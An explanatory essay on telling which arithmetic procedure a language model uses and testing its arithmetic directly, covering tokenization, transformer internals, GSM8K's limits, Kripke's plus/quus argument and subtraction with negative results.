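# How to Tell Which Arithmetic Procedure a Language Model Uses, and How to Test Its Arithmetic Skills Directly

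## One answer, many possible procedures

Large language models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Given the text "36 + 59 =", a model will normally write 95. It learned to do this during training, without anyone programming in an addition routine. Different procedures can produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

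Arithmetic is well suited to studying this question because each problem has exactly one right answer and people already know several ways to reach it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the main candidates for how language models do it. A model may have learned a general algorithm, like the vertical addition that children learn at school. It may have memorised problems and answers from its training text. Or it may combine many simple rules, each of which covers only some numbers. All of these can give the right answer to a given problem, but they can differ on problems that nobody has tried yet.

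### Function and procedure

The function determines which answer goes with each input, and the procedure is the sequence of steps that produces the answer. Logicians have long worked with both notions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains the difference. In set theory, a function is a set of pairs, so addition is the set that matches (36, 59) with 95, (36, 60) with 96, and so on. Two functions with the same pairs are the same function. In the lambda calculus, a formal notation for computation, a function is instead a rule for getting from input to output. "Add one" and "add two, then subtract one" are different rules, even though they give the same result for every number.

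The vision scientist David Marr drew a related distinction in 1982, often illustrated with a cash register. In the University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the top level is the theory of addition, with laws such as commutativity (the order of the operands makes no difference). The next level is the algorithm, which adds the least significant digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. Coolen (2026), in *A Theoretical Position Statement on Mechanism Underlying Numerical Cognition*, quotes the questions that Marr attached to each level. Marr's question about the algorithm also covers how the system represents its input and output. This matters a good deal for language models, which do not receive numbers in the form people see on paper. Coolen also reports a standing complaint that Marr's scheme gives little guidance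 on how to find evidence for an answer at any level.

Strictly speaking, a procedure that goes wrong on some inputs computes a different function from addition, one that agrees with it over some range. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented such a function, "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who had tried only numbers below 57 could not tell the two apart.

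### Worked examples

In 36 + 59 the operands are 36 and 59 and the operator is +. Column addition starts at the right: 6 + 9 is 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give the general form. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i, and let cᵢ be the carry that comes into it, with c₀ = 0. Then:

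Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ  
sᵢ = Tᵢ mod 10  
cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋

Here sᵢ is the digit written in column i, "mod 10" keeps only the last digit of the total, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 36 + 59, T₀ is 15, which gives the digit 5 and a carry of 1. T₁ is 8 + 1 = 9, which gives the digit 9 and no carry. The same three lines work for numbers of any length.

A second way is recall. A network that has stored the fact that 36 + 59 = 95 doesn't need columns or a carry. The difficulty is that the table of stored sums grows quickly. It needs 10,000 entries to cover all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a million for pairs from 0 to 999, and about 10²⁰ for pairs of ten-digit numbers. Most other procedures still use recall on a smaller scale. Column addition, for example, needs some way to get 6 + 9 = 15.

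Another procedure is to work out the rough size and the last digit separately and then combine them, without carrying a 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does something close to this on this sum. Suppose the rough estimate is about 92. The last digits, 6 and 9, give a total ending in 5. The numbers ending in 5 nearest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Any estimate that is off by less than 5 leads to the right answer.

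Finally, one can round: 59 is nearly 60, 36 + 60 is 96, and taking back the extra 1 leaves 95.

People use many of these methods. *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety* (Ashkenazi and Najjar, 2018) sorts the ways college students add two-digit numbers into thirteen categories, including adding in columns, recalling the answer, rounding one or both numbers up or down, and breaking up the units or the tens. It has no separate category for combining the sum's rough size with its last digit. A list of human methods is therefore a useful source of hypotheses about a network, but we have no reason to think the list is complete.

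Multiplication can be done in even more ways. Long multiplication of 47 × 36 starts with 47 × 6. Here 7 × 6 is 42, which gives a 2 and a carry of 4, and 4 × 6 is 24, plus 4 is 28, so the first partial product is 282. The second is 47 × 30 = 1410, and 282 + 1410 = 1692. One can instead split 47 into 40 and 7 and add 40 × 36 = 1440 to 7 × 36 = 252, which also gives 1692. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) treats these as separate procedures and also includes rounding with a correction, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1. For 47 × 36, that would be 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 = 1800 − 108 = 1692.

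Long multiplication and splitting are more alike than their names suggest. Both break one factor into tens and units and add the partial products. Balter and his co-authors point out that the procedures differ in the number of partial products, carries and adjustments they require, and in the errors that follow when a step is missed. Long multiplication goes all the way down to single digits, with explicit carries, whereas splitting leaves open how one obtains 7 × 36. A claim that a model "uses splitting" therefore describes only the upper steps of a calculation. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, a study of how people multiply, one questionnaire option is to solve 4 × 19 by starting from a familiar problem, as (4 × 15) + (4 × 4), which also leaves open how one obtains each product.

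A model also need not use the same procedure for every problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that a model uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths.

### Tokens and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word, or some digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. The number 402 is therefore three tokens in the first group of models but only one in the second, and those models have to learn that it contains a 4, a 0 and a 2 because nothing in the token itself shows this.

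With longer numbers, it also matters where the grouping starts. If it starts from the right, 44505 + 9416 becomes 44|505 + 9|416, and *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) shows that this amounts to ordinary arithmetic in base 1000. The right-hand tokens give 505 + 416 = 921, the left-hand ones give 44 + 9 = 53, and the answer is 53|921. But according to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so the same problem becomes 445|05 + 941|6. Here 445 counts hundreds and 941 counts tens, so adding the tokens in pairs would give the wrong answer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use commas to force grouping from the right, as in 44,505. Grouping can also produce its own pattern of errors.

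Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that later work on arithmetic has largely adopted. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. The stream carries the results of earlier layers to later ones without processing them, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it.

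Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component that do the adding, move information from one token position to another. In the prompt "36 + 59 =", the vector at "=" initially contains no information about 36 or 59, so heads have to move information about both numbers there before the network can produce a sum at that position. Heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at 36 never contains anything about 59.

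The other components are the MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons. Each MLP neuron switches on to some degree for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion, so that a layer's output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k and vₖ is its fixed vector. A neuron might, for instance, switch on when both operands are odd, and its vector might raise the scores of even answers. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

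### The leading digit comes first

A language model writes an answer from left to right, the reverse of the order used in column addition. In 147 + 255 = 402, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, column addition finds the 2 first, then the 0, then the 4. A model with one-digit tokens has to write the 4 first. Yet the 4 depends on the units digits, because 7 + 5 produces a carry that raises the tens column from 9 to 10, which produces another carry into the hundreds. If the 255 were 252, neither carry would occur and the sum would be 399, with a 3 as its first digit instead of a 4.

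*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about the order in which an algorithm outputs the digits of a sum. If it starts with the most significant digit, it must have access to all the digits of both operands from the first digit it writes. An algorithm that starts with the least significant digit can use only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step. This is why some researchers train models on reversed numbers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a format that reverses both the operands and the answer, so that the digits are written in the same order as the carries are computed.

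A carrying procedure can write the leading digit first, though this is awkward because the network has to work out the carries before it writes. The operands are already in the prompt, and attention heads can reach every digit of them. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the right. The carry into the leading column therefore depends on the first column to its right that does not sum to 9. Usually that is the next column, but in the worst case it is the units column. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555555555 + 444444448, where every other column sums to 9. The answer is 1000000003, but it would be 999999999 if the final 8 were a 4.

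Rough estimation avoids much of this work because it gives the leading digits directly. It is less reliable near round numbers, since "about 400" could mean a first digit of 3 or 4. Longer tokens reduce the need for carries but don't remove it. A model that writes 402 as one token produces all three digits together, but in 147,600 + 255,400 = 403,000, the first token, 403, still depends on a carry from the last three digits.

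### Three settings for a calculation

A model may calculate within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input to the next token, with no intermediate steps written down. The calculation then happens entirely in the activations, and the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. According to Elhage and colleagues, GPT-3 has 96 layers, and it uses the same number for a two-digit sum as for a twenty-digit one. An answer of several tokens takes one pass per token, and each digit already written becomes input for the next. If the model writes only the answer, though, there is still no working to inspect.

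In the second setting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With this written working, also called chain of thought, the network doesn't have to hold everything at once, because later runs can read what earlier ones wrote. It also solves the problem of order, because the model can work through the columns from the right and then copy out the finished number from the left. Lee and colleagues train small models on such working. For 128 + 367, it records 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, digit 5, carry 1; then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, digit 9, carry 0; then 1 + 3 + 0 = 4; and finally 495. Larger models produce looser versions in ordinary prose, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts the statements in such texts by type, with a separate category for those that add a carry from an earlier column. The prompt writer can also impose the steps.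 One prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* makes the model split each number into a list of digits and operate on the lists, and it avoids the word "addition" so as not to trigger a method the model has already learned.

In the third setting, the model writes code such as "print(47 * 36)" and a computer runs it. The model has to choose the operation, get the operands right and report the output. The programming language and the processor determine the procedure used for the multiplication.

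A finding about one setting does not carry over to another, because the model produces answers differently in each. A model that never fails with code may be unable to multiply the same numbers without it, and one that writes out flawless column addition may add in a different way when it has to answer at once. Even in written working, each small step, such as 6 + 9 = 15, comes from forward passes, and the text does not show whether the network recalled that fact or worked it out. Testers therefore need to establish which setting applies, since many current products produce working by default, hide some of it from the user, or can run code.

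### What depends on the procedure

The procedure matters in practice because no test can cover every addition problem. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers alone, and for longer numbers a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the pairs. How a model does on the untested problems depends on its procedure. A model that recalls stored answers fails on any pair it hasn't stored, whether or not the sum involves a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit fails when the estimate is too far off, and its answer then has the correct last digit but is wrong by a multiple of ten. A model that rounds one number and then corrects the result fails if it corrects in the wrong direction, for example by calculating 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 + 1 = 97.

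Column addition is the procedure most likely to work on longer numbers. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), which describes an AI agent that writes an addition algorithm directly into a model's weights, explains why: "A correct algorithm extrapolates by construction". But the algorithm also has to receive the right digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) notes that a test with longer numbers checks at once whether the model can represent such numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them. A model that fails on twenty-digit numbers may therefore have a sound procedure but lose track of which digit belongs in which column.

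Knowing the procedure also helps in judging whether to believe a model's account of its own working. Asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, a model may reply that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a correct method, and the training text contains many school explanations like it. The model could give the same reply whether it had carried a 1 or combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Checking the reply therefore requires evidence about the procedure other than the model's own description.

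## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems from 2021, is one of the most widely used tests of arithmetic in language models. Its test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer, her daily earnings in dollars, is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. Marking usually compares only the model's final number with the correct one, and the score is the percentage of matches.

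To reach 18, a model has to interpret eating and baking as using up eggs, choose subtraction for them and multiplication for the price, put the steps in the right order, and calculate correctly. If it leaves out the baking, its answer is 26. If it plans every step correctly but calculates 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, its answer is 16. Both answers score zero, although only the second results from an arithmetic error. Balter and colleagues point out that GSM8K scores in general mix language understanding, planning and computation, so it is hard to attribute a failure to any one of them.

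An overall score can also hide differences within arithmetic itself. Here is an invented example, in which two models each do 200 additions:

| | Correct out of 100 two-digit sums | Correct out of 100 six-digit sums | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 62 | 80% |
| Model B | 66 | 94 | 80% |

The models have the same score but opposite strengths. With 150 short sums and 50 long ones, A would have scored 89% and B 73%. An average over subtraction problems can hide two opposite results in the same way. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted the numbers in GSM8K's questions and answers and found that 94.9% are below 1,000. A GSM8K score therefore gives very little information about how well a model handles six-digit numbers.

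### Separating the set-up from the calculation

One remedy is to test the parts of a word problem separately. Cheng, Cao and colleagues do this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025). In one GSM8K question they use, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In the original version, the model has to give Weng's pay, $10. To test calculation alone, they give the model the expression 12 × (50/60) and ask for its value. To test the set-up alone, they give it the story and ask only for the expression. In a final version, they replace the numbers with letters, so the right answer is x × (y/60).

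Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Without written working, the models made fewer mistakes in writing the expression than in calculating its value. Averaged over four models, allowing written working raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on calculation but only 6.7 points on the version with letters. So when these models score badly without working, arithmetic is usually the main reason. But they also often set up the problem incorrectly. Llama 3 8B wrote the right expression with letters for 45.7% of problems, and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%.

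Separate tests don't show that a model goes through these stages when it answers a whole problem at once. To check this, Cheng and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another. They took activations from a story that calls for 5 + 3 and copied them into a run on a story that calls for 11 − 7. When they copied layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, the answer 18 became more probable. Since 18 is 11 + 7, the choice of addition had carried over but the numbers had not. When they copied layer 18, the model favoured 8, the answer to the first story. In these short problems, the model had selected the operation before it calculated the answer. The experiment doesn't show how it got from 5 and 3 to 8.

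Barman, Naim and Asher separate the stages in another way in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They pair 214 GSM8K problems with new ones that have the same structure but a different story and different numbers. For example, the problem about Janet's eggs becomes one about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first solves the new problem directly. Separately, it reads the original problem, with a letter for each quantity, and writes a general expression, (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own expression to the new numbers: (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

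Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write an expression and apply it. The direct scores did not show this larger gap. With a 13-digit number in every problem, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%. On the 191 problems for which it wrote the right expression, it got the right answer 181 times with the ordinary numbers but only 90 times with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it wrote the right expression for more than 85% of the original problems.

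For these figures, Barman and colleagues supplied the letters and their values, which removed part of the work of reading a problem. They also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes long working before it answers, and accepted only exact answers. In a control test, Qwen3-32B received the same list of values and solved 45.3% of the large-number problems directly, so writing the general expression gave no advantage.

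The two studies seem to disagree about which stage is harder. Cheng and colleagues found expressions easier than answers. But on 190 addition and subtraction word problems, Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 90.0% of the numerical answers right and only 64.7% of the formulas. This is partly because formulas were marked more strictly and had to match the expected one exactly. Whether the model writes out its working probably matters too. In another of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B followed a stated rule of one to five operations, using either letters or small numbers. When it gave only the result, it scored 83.8% with letters and 27.5% with numbers, even though it got 99.6% of the individual calculations right on their own. When it wrote out the intermediate results, it scored 72.9% with letters and 97.2% with numbers. Qwen3-8B, however, did better with letters than with numbers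 even when it wrote out the intermediate results, so neither stage is always the weaker one.

The stages are also not fully independent. Shrestha and colleagues took 100 GSM8K questions and replaced the numbers with others of various sizes, up to the millions, while keeping the required steps the same. This gave 5,000 problems for each size range. For every wrong response, GPT-4o translated the reasoning into Python code. If the code produced the right answer, the mistake was counted as a miscalculated or miscopied number, and otherwise as a reasoning error. In a manual check of 200 responses, this method classified 197 correctly. Between the smallest and largest numbers, reasoning errors rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 10 for WizardMath 7B, but hardly at all for GPT-4o.

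Shrestha and colleagues also find that models calculate less accurately inside word problems than on bare sums, so if a model does well on bare sums, we can't attribute all its failures on word problems to the set-up. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GSM8K problems produce activations outside the region that bare equations occupy, which may explain the difference in accuracy. This is a reason not to assume that the model calculates the same way in both cases, though it doesn't prove that it calculates differently. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) measures arithmetic inside word problems. GSM8K's worked solutions mark each calculation, so the model can read the question and the solution up to one of these marks and then supply the next number. Since the solution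 has already set out the calculation, a wrong number there is an arithmetic error.

### Remembered and rewritten problems

A model may also have seen GSM8K's questions and answers during training. Researchers have tested for this with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading ones showed little or no gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could equally come from memorisation or from the new problems being harder in some way nobody controlled for.

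In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues look for memorisation more directly. They put other GSM8K questions before the one they are testing, and count it as memorised if this makes its text less probable to the model. By this measure, Falcon3-3B had memorised 78.1% of the questions, Llama-3.2-3B 34.9% and Qwen3-4B 28.2%. The figure was 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text is older than GSM8K. The measure doesn't show how many of the memorised problems a model could have solved without having seen them, so one can't simply subtract these percentages from the models' scores.

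Rewriting the problems can make memory less useful, but each kind of rewriting leaves something a model could still remember. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* changes the wording and keeps the numbers, so the old answer is still correct. Senatorov and colleagues' version, GSM8K+, keeps the story but redefines the four operators for each problem, so that "+" might stand for 2a + 3b. A remembered answer is then wrong, but the model could still reuse a remembered solution plan. The strange operators also make the problems harder, so a lower score on GSM8K+ doesn't measure memorisation alone.

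The mildest change to a question is replacing its numbers with new ones of the same length. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, this raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of reasoning errors by 6 percentage points over the original questions, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by 2.

### Plus and quus

Even a perfect score on entirely new problems covers only a finite number of cases. Barman and colleagues connect this to an argument from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

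On this view, the right answer is 5. Nothing in the person's past sums contradicts this suggestion, absurd as it is. Appealing to another rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, doesn't help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic can answer that "count" really meant "quount", which agrees with counting only in the cases so far. The cut-off could also lie at any other point beyond the person's experience, with any answer after it, so infinitely many rules fit the same finite record. Kripke accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that the person meant plus.

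Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the person's past sums. A test with new problems, even ones with longer numbers, only adds cases to a finite list. They conclude that high accuracy on such a test isn't enough to show that a model has learned the rule for addition.

One reply is to consider what a person or a model *would* answer, as well as the answers so far. A trained model is disposed to respond in some way to every prompt it can take in. Barman and colleagues object that we still need something to show that this is a disposition to add and not to quadd. Philosophers have also objected that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to process, and that people can be disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Smith systematically gets sums wrong,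 answering 28 to 19 + 19 as if there were no carrying. If Smith's dispositions determined what "+" means, 28 would be correct.

Another reply appeals to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A system with the right bias would learn plus and ignore quus. Barman and colleagues accept that one can build in such a bias, and that a transformer can in principle run any computable procedure. But this doesn't show that the model can learn and follow rules in general.

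Kripke's own solution is that 125 is correct because a community of speakers shares a practice of accepting it and correcting people who say 5. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test with a fixed list of answers isn't part of any such practice. Even if the community determines which answer is correct, that doesn't tell us what ability produced the model's answer.

These objections seem to me stronger against theories of meaning than against arithmetic tests. A tester has already decided that 28 is the wrong answer to 19 + 19, so there is no need to find out what the model means by "+". The tester does need to know how the model does on problems outside the test, and statistics can help with that. If a model were wrong on 1% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting every one of 500 randomly chosen pairs right. But we can't infer anything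 about 21-digit numbers from a sample of three-digit pairs unless we assume something about how the model works.

### Sums longer than those in training

With longer numbers, a rule like quus is no longer so far-fetched. Barman and colleagues trained several small models further on 50,000 addition problems each, with a limit on the length of the operands. They then tested them on sums within that limit and beyond it, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right:

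| Model | Longest operands in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Llama-3.2-1B almost always gets addition wrong when the numbers have 16 or 17 digits. Someone who tested it only on numbers of up to 15 digits would miss this and conclude that it can add.

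Giving Qwen3-0.6B information about which column each digit belongs to raised its accuracy to 72.85% on sums one or two digits longer than in training, and to 34.20% on sums three or four digits longer. This information contains nothing about carrying, so part of the original failure probably came from lining up the digits rather than adding them. Another method gives the model a numerical representation of each operand and trains it to track quantities such as carries. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 73.40% and 10.35% on the same two groups of sums, respectively. In Llama-3.2-1B, it also made remainders of the sum easier to read from the activations.

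The experiments show that the kind of failure described in Kripke's argument really happens, at least in small models with this training. They don't prove the argument, which would apply just as well to a model that made no errors at any length anyone tried.

### From the function to the procedure

Kripke's argument is about which function someone has learned. Suppose we could settle that, at least over a limited range, by giving a model all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and finding every answer correct. With no errors to examine, we still couldn't tell from the answers whether the model used column addition or one of the other procedures.

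Even when the prompt specifies a procedure, a correct answer doesn't show that the model followed it. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for column addition and asked them to write down, at each step, the digits left to add, the carry and the result so far. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Of its 1,000 responses, 594 gave the correct sum, but only 28 of those sums matched the result of the written steps. For 55900 + 40560, it added a 0 to the result at every step, which led to 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Overall, it wrote the right carry in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had written the same carry every time. Something other than the written steps must have produced most of the correct sums, yet a score based on answers alone would count all 594 as successes at following the rule.

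Examining the network's internals gives us more evidence. If a model had a mechanism that handled carries the same way in every column, we would have some reason to expect it to work in the next column too, and to doubt that the model had a quus-like cut-off.

Kripke objected to a similar appeal to the workings of machines. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains the objection with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. Every real machine eventually breaks down, so we can say that it multiplies only if we ignore its malfunctions. But calling something a malfunction already assumes that the machine is supposed to multiply. With a calculator we can rely on its designers' intentions, but nobody designed the addition procedure that a language model picks up in training. We could describe a wrong answer to a 21-digit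 sum as a failure to add, or as the normal behaviour of a system that adds only up to 20 digits. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes the objection, arguing that the standard account of how physical systems compute can avoid this circularity. The choice of description makes little difference to testing, because both descriptions predict the same wrong answer.

Different procedures can also fit the same internal evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork, and many reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers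 changed those states to see how the output responded. Stricter criteria might rule out some of these explanations, but even with complete access to the network, the researchers could not narrow the explanations down to one procedure.

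## Why addition, subtraction, multiplication and division must be tested separately

A model that adds 47 and 36 correctly may still get 47 × 36 or 36 − 47 wrong. Averaging the operations into one score for "arithmetic ability" can hide this difference. A mechanism found for addition may not also do the subtracting or multiplying. A wrong written answer doesn't prove that the model could not calculate the right one, because the model may have made the mistake only when writing the answer down.

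### Averaging the operations

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of the strongest models of 2025 on 500 problems per task. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and could be negative or have decimals. The instructions forbade calculators and code, and an answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. Here are some of the scores, in per cent, with the plain average of the three in the last column:

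| Model and setting | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 64.4 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal reasoning | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5, maximal reasoning | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 95.9 |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Qwen3 without reasoning score equally well on average, but GPT-5 is 12 points ahead on addition and subtraction, and Qwen3 is 9 points ahead on division. Writing out long working nearly removed GPT-5's differences in accuracy between operations, but it used an average of 3,779 tokens for an addition or subtraction, 8,749 for a multiplication and 16,165 for a division. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote thousands of tokens per problem, but got fewer than half of the multiplications and divisions right.

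The first column is itself an average of addition and subtraction, because Kreitner and colleagues put both into one task. A model that could add but failed whenever the result was negative would only have a lower score in this column.

Models also learn the operations at different times. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026), a model in training mastered addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, and division last. According to the paper, this is because multiplication involves adding partial products, and division means finding a quotient by working back from multiplication.

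### Subtraction with a negative result

In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models, two each from the Gemma-2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. A pretrained model has learned to continue text but has not yet had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches it to respond to requests.

The subtraction problems used numbers that each model encodes as a single token. For Qwen3 and Gemma-2 these are the digits 0 to 9, which give 45 problems a − b where a is larger and 45 where b is larger. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 were tested on a sample of 2,000 problems with numbers up to 999. Every problem was put into five differently worded prompts, and the model could write at most 20 tokens in response.

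Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of the additions right but only about 57% of the subtractions. OLMo-2-32B dropped from over 99% to about 56%. Nearly all of the loss came from negative results. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were almost perfect on problems like 8 − 3, but scored below 5% on problems like 3 − 8. A score of 57% suggests a model that is unreliable at subtraction in general, whereas Qwen3-8B was reliable on one kind of problem and almost always wrong on the other. (These results would give Qwen3-8B about 52% on the 90 problems. The 57% fits if one also counts the ten problems with equal numbers, such as 4 − 4, although Jobanputra and colleagues say they left these out.)

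The cause could be the subtraction or the negative result. To find out which, Jobanputra and colleagues rewrote the problems as −b + a, so that 3 − 8 becomes −8 + 3. The operation is now addition, but the answer is still −5. The models showed the same pattern of failures, which suggests that the negative result is the cause. The pattern also appeared with numbers of up to three tokens.

When results are positive, subtraction is not necessarily harder than addition. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave the older model GPT-NeoX-20B problems with operands and results of at most 520, apparently none of them negative. On the larger numbers, it scored 95% on subtraction and 79% on addition. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B made no mistakes on either operation in a test where each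 prompt contained one worked example, no column needed a carry, and every result was a positive three-digit number.

### Do the models just omit the minus sign?

Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models often find the right number but leave out the minus sign. To test this, they marked the answers again and ignored the sign, so that 5 counted as correct for 3 − 8. The table shows percentage scores on problems with negative results, for prompts with no worked examples and with five. The last column gives the ordinary score of the instruction-tuned versions without examples.

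| Model | No examples | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
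| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Without examples, the conclusion fits only the two OLMo-2 models well. Ignoring the sign raises OLMo-2-13B's score from 3.7% to 95.6%, so nearly all of its wrong answers were right apart from the sign. But it raises Qwen3-8B's score only from 4.4% to 36.9%, so about two thirds of its wrong answers had some other fault. The sign alone also accounts for fewer than half of the errors in the remaining five models. The scores don't show what the other errors were. Confusion about the answer format is unlikely to explain all of them, since Qwen3-8B did almost perfectly with the same prompts when the result was positive.

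With five examples, the conclusion fits all eight models, since at least three quarters of each model's errors were wrong only in the sign. The examples helped most models find the number but did little to help them get the sign right. Only Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-13B wrote many more correct negative answers, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.4% with no examples to 15.1% with ten.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Several ask for the "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 8 is 5, so a model that writes 5 may have answered correctly. Prompts with only symbols would help to rule this out.

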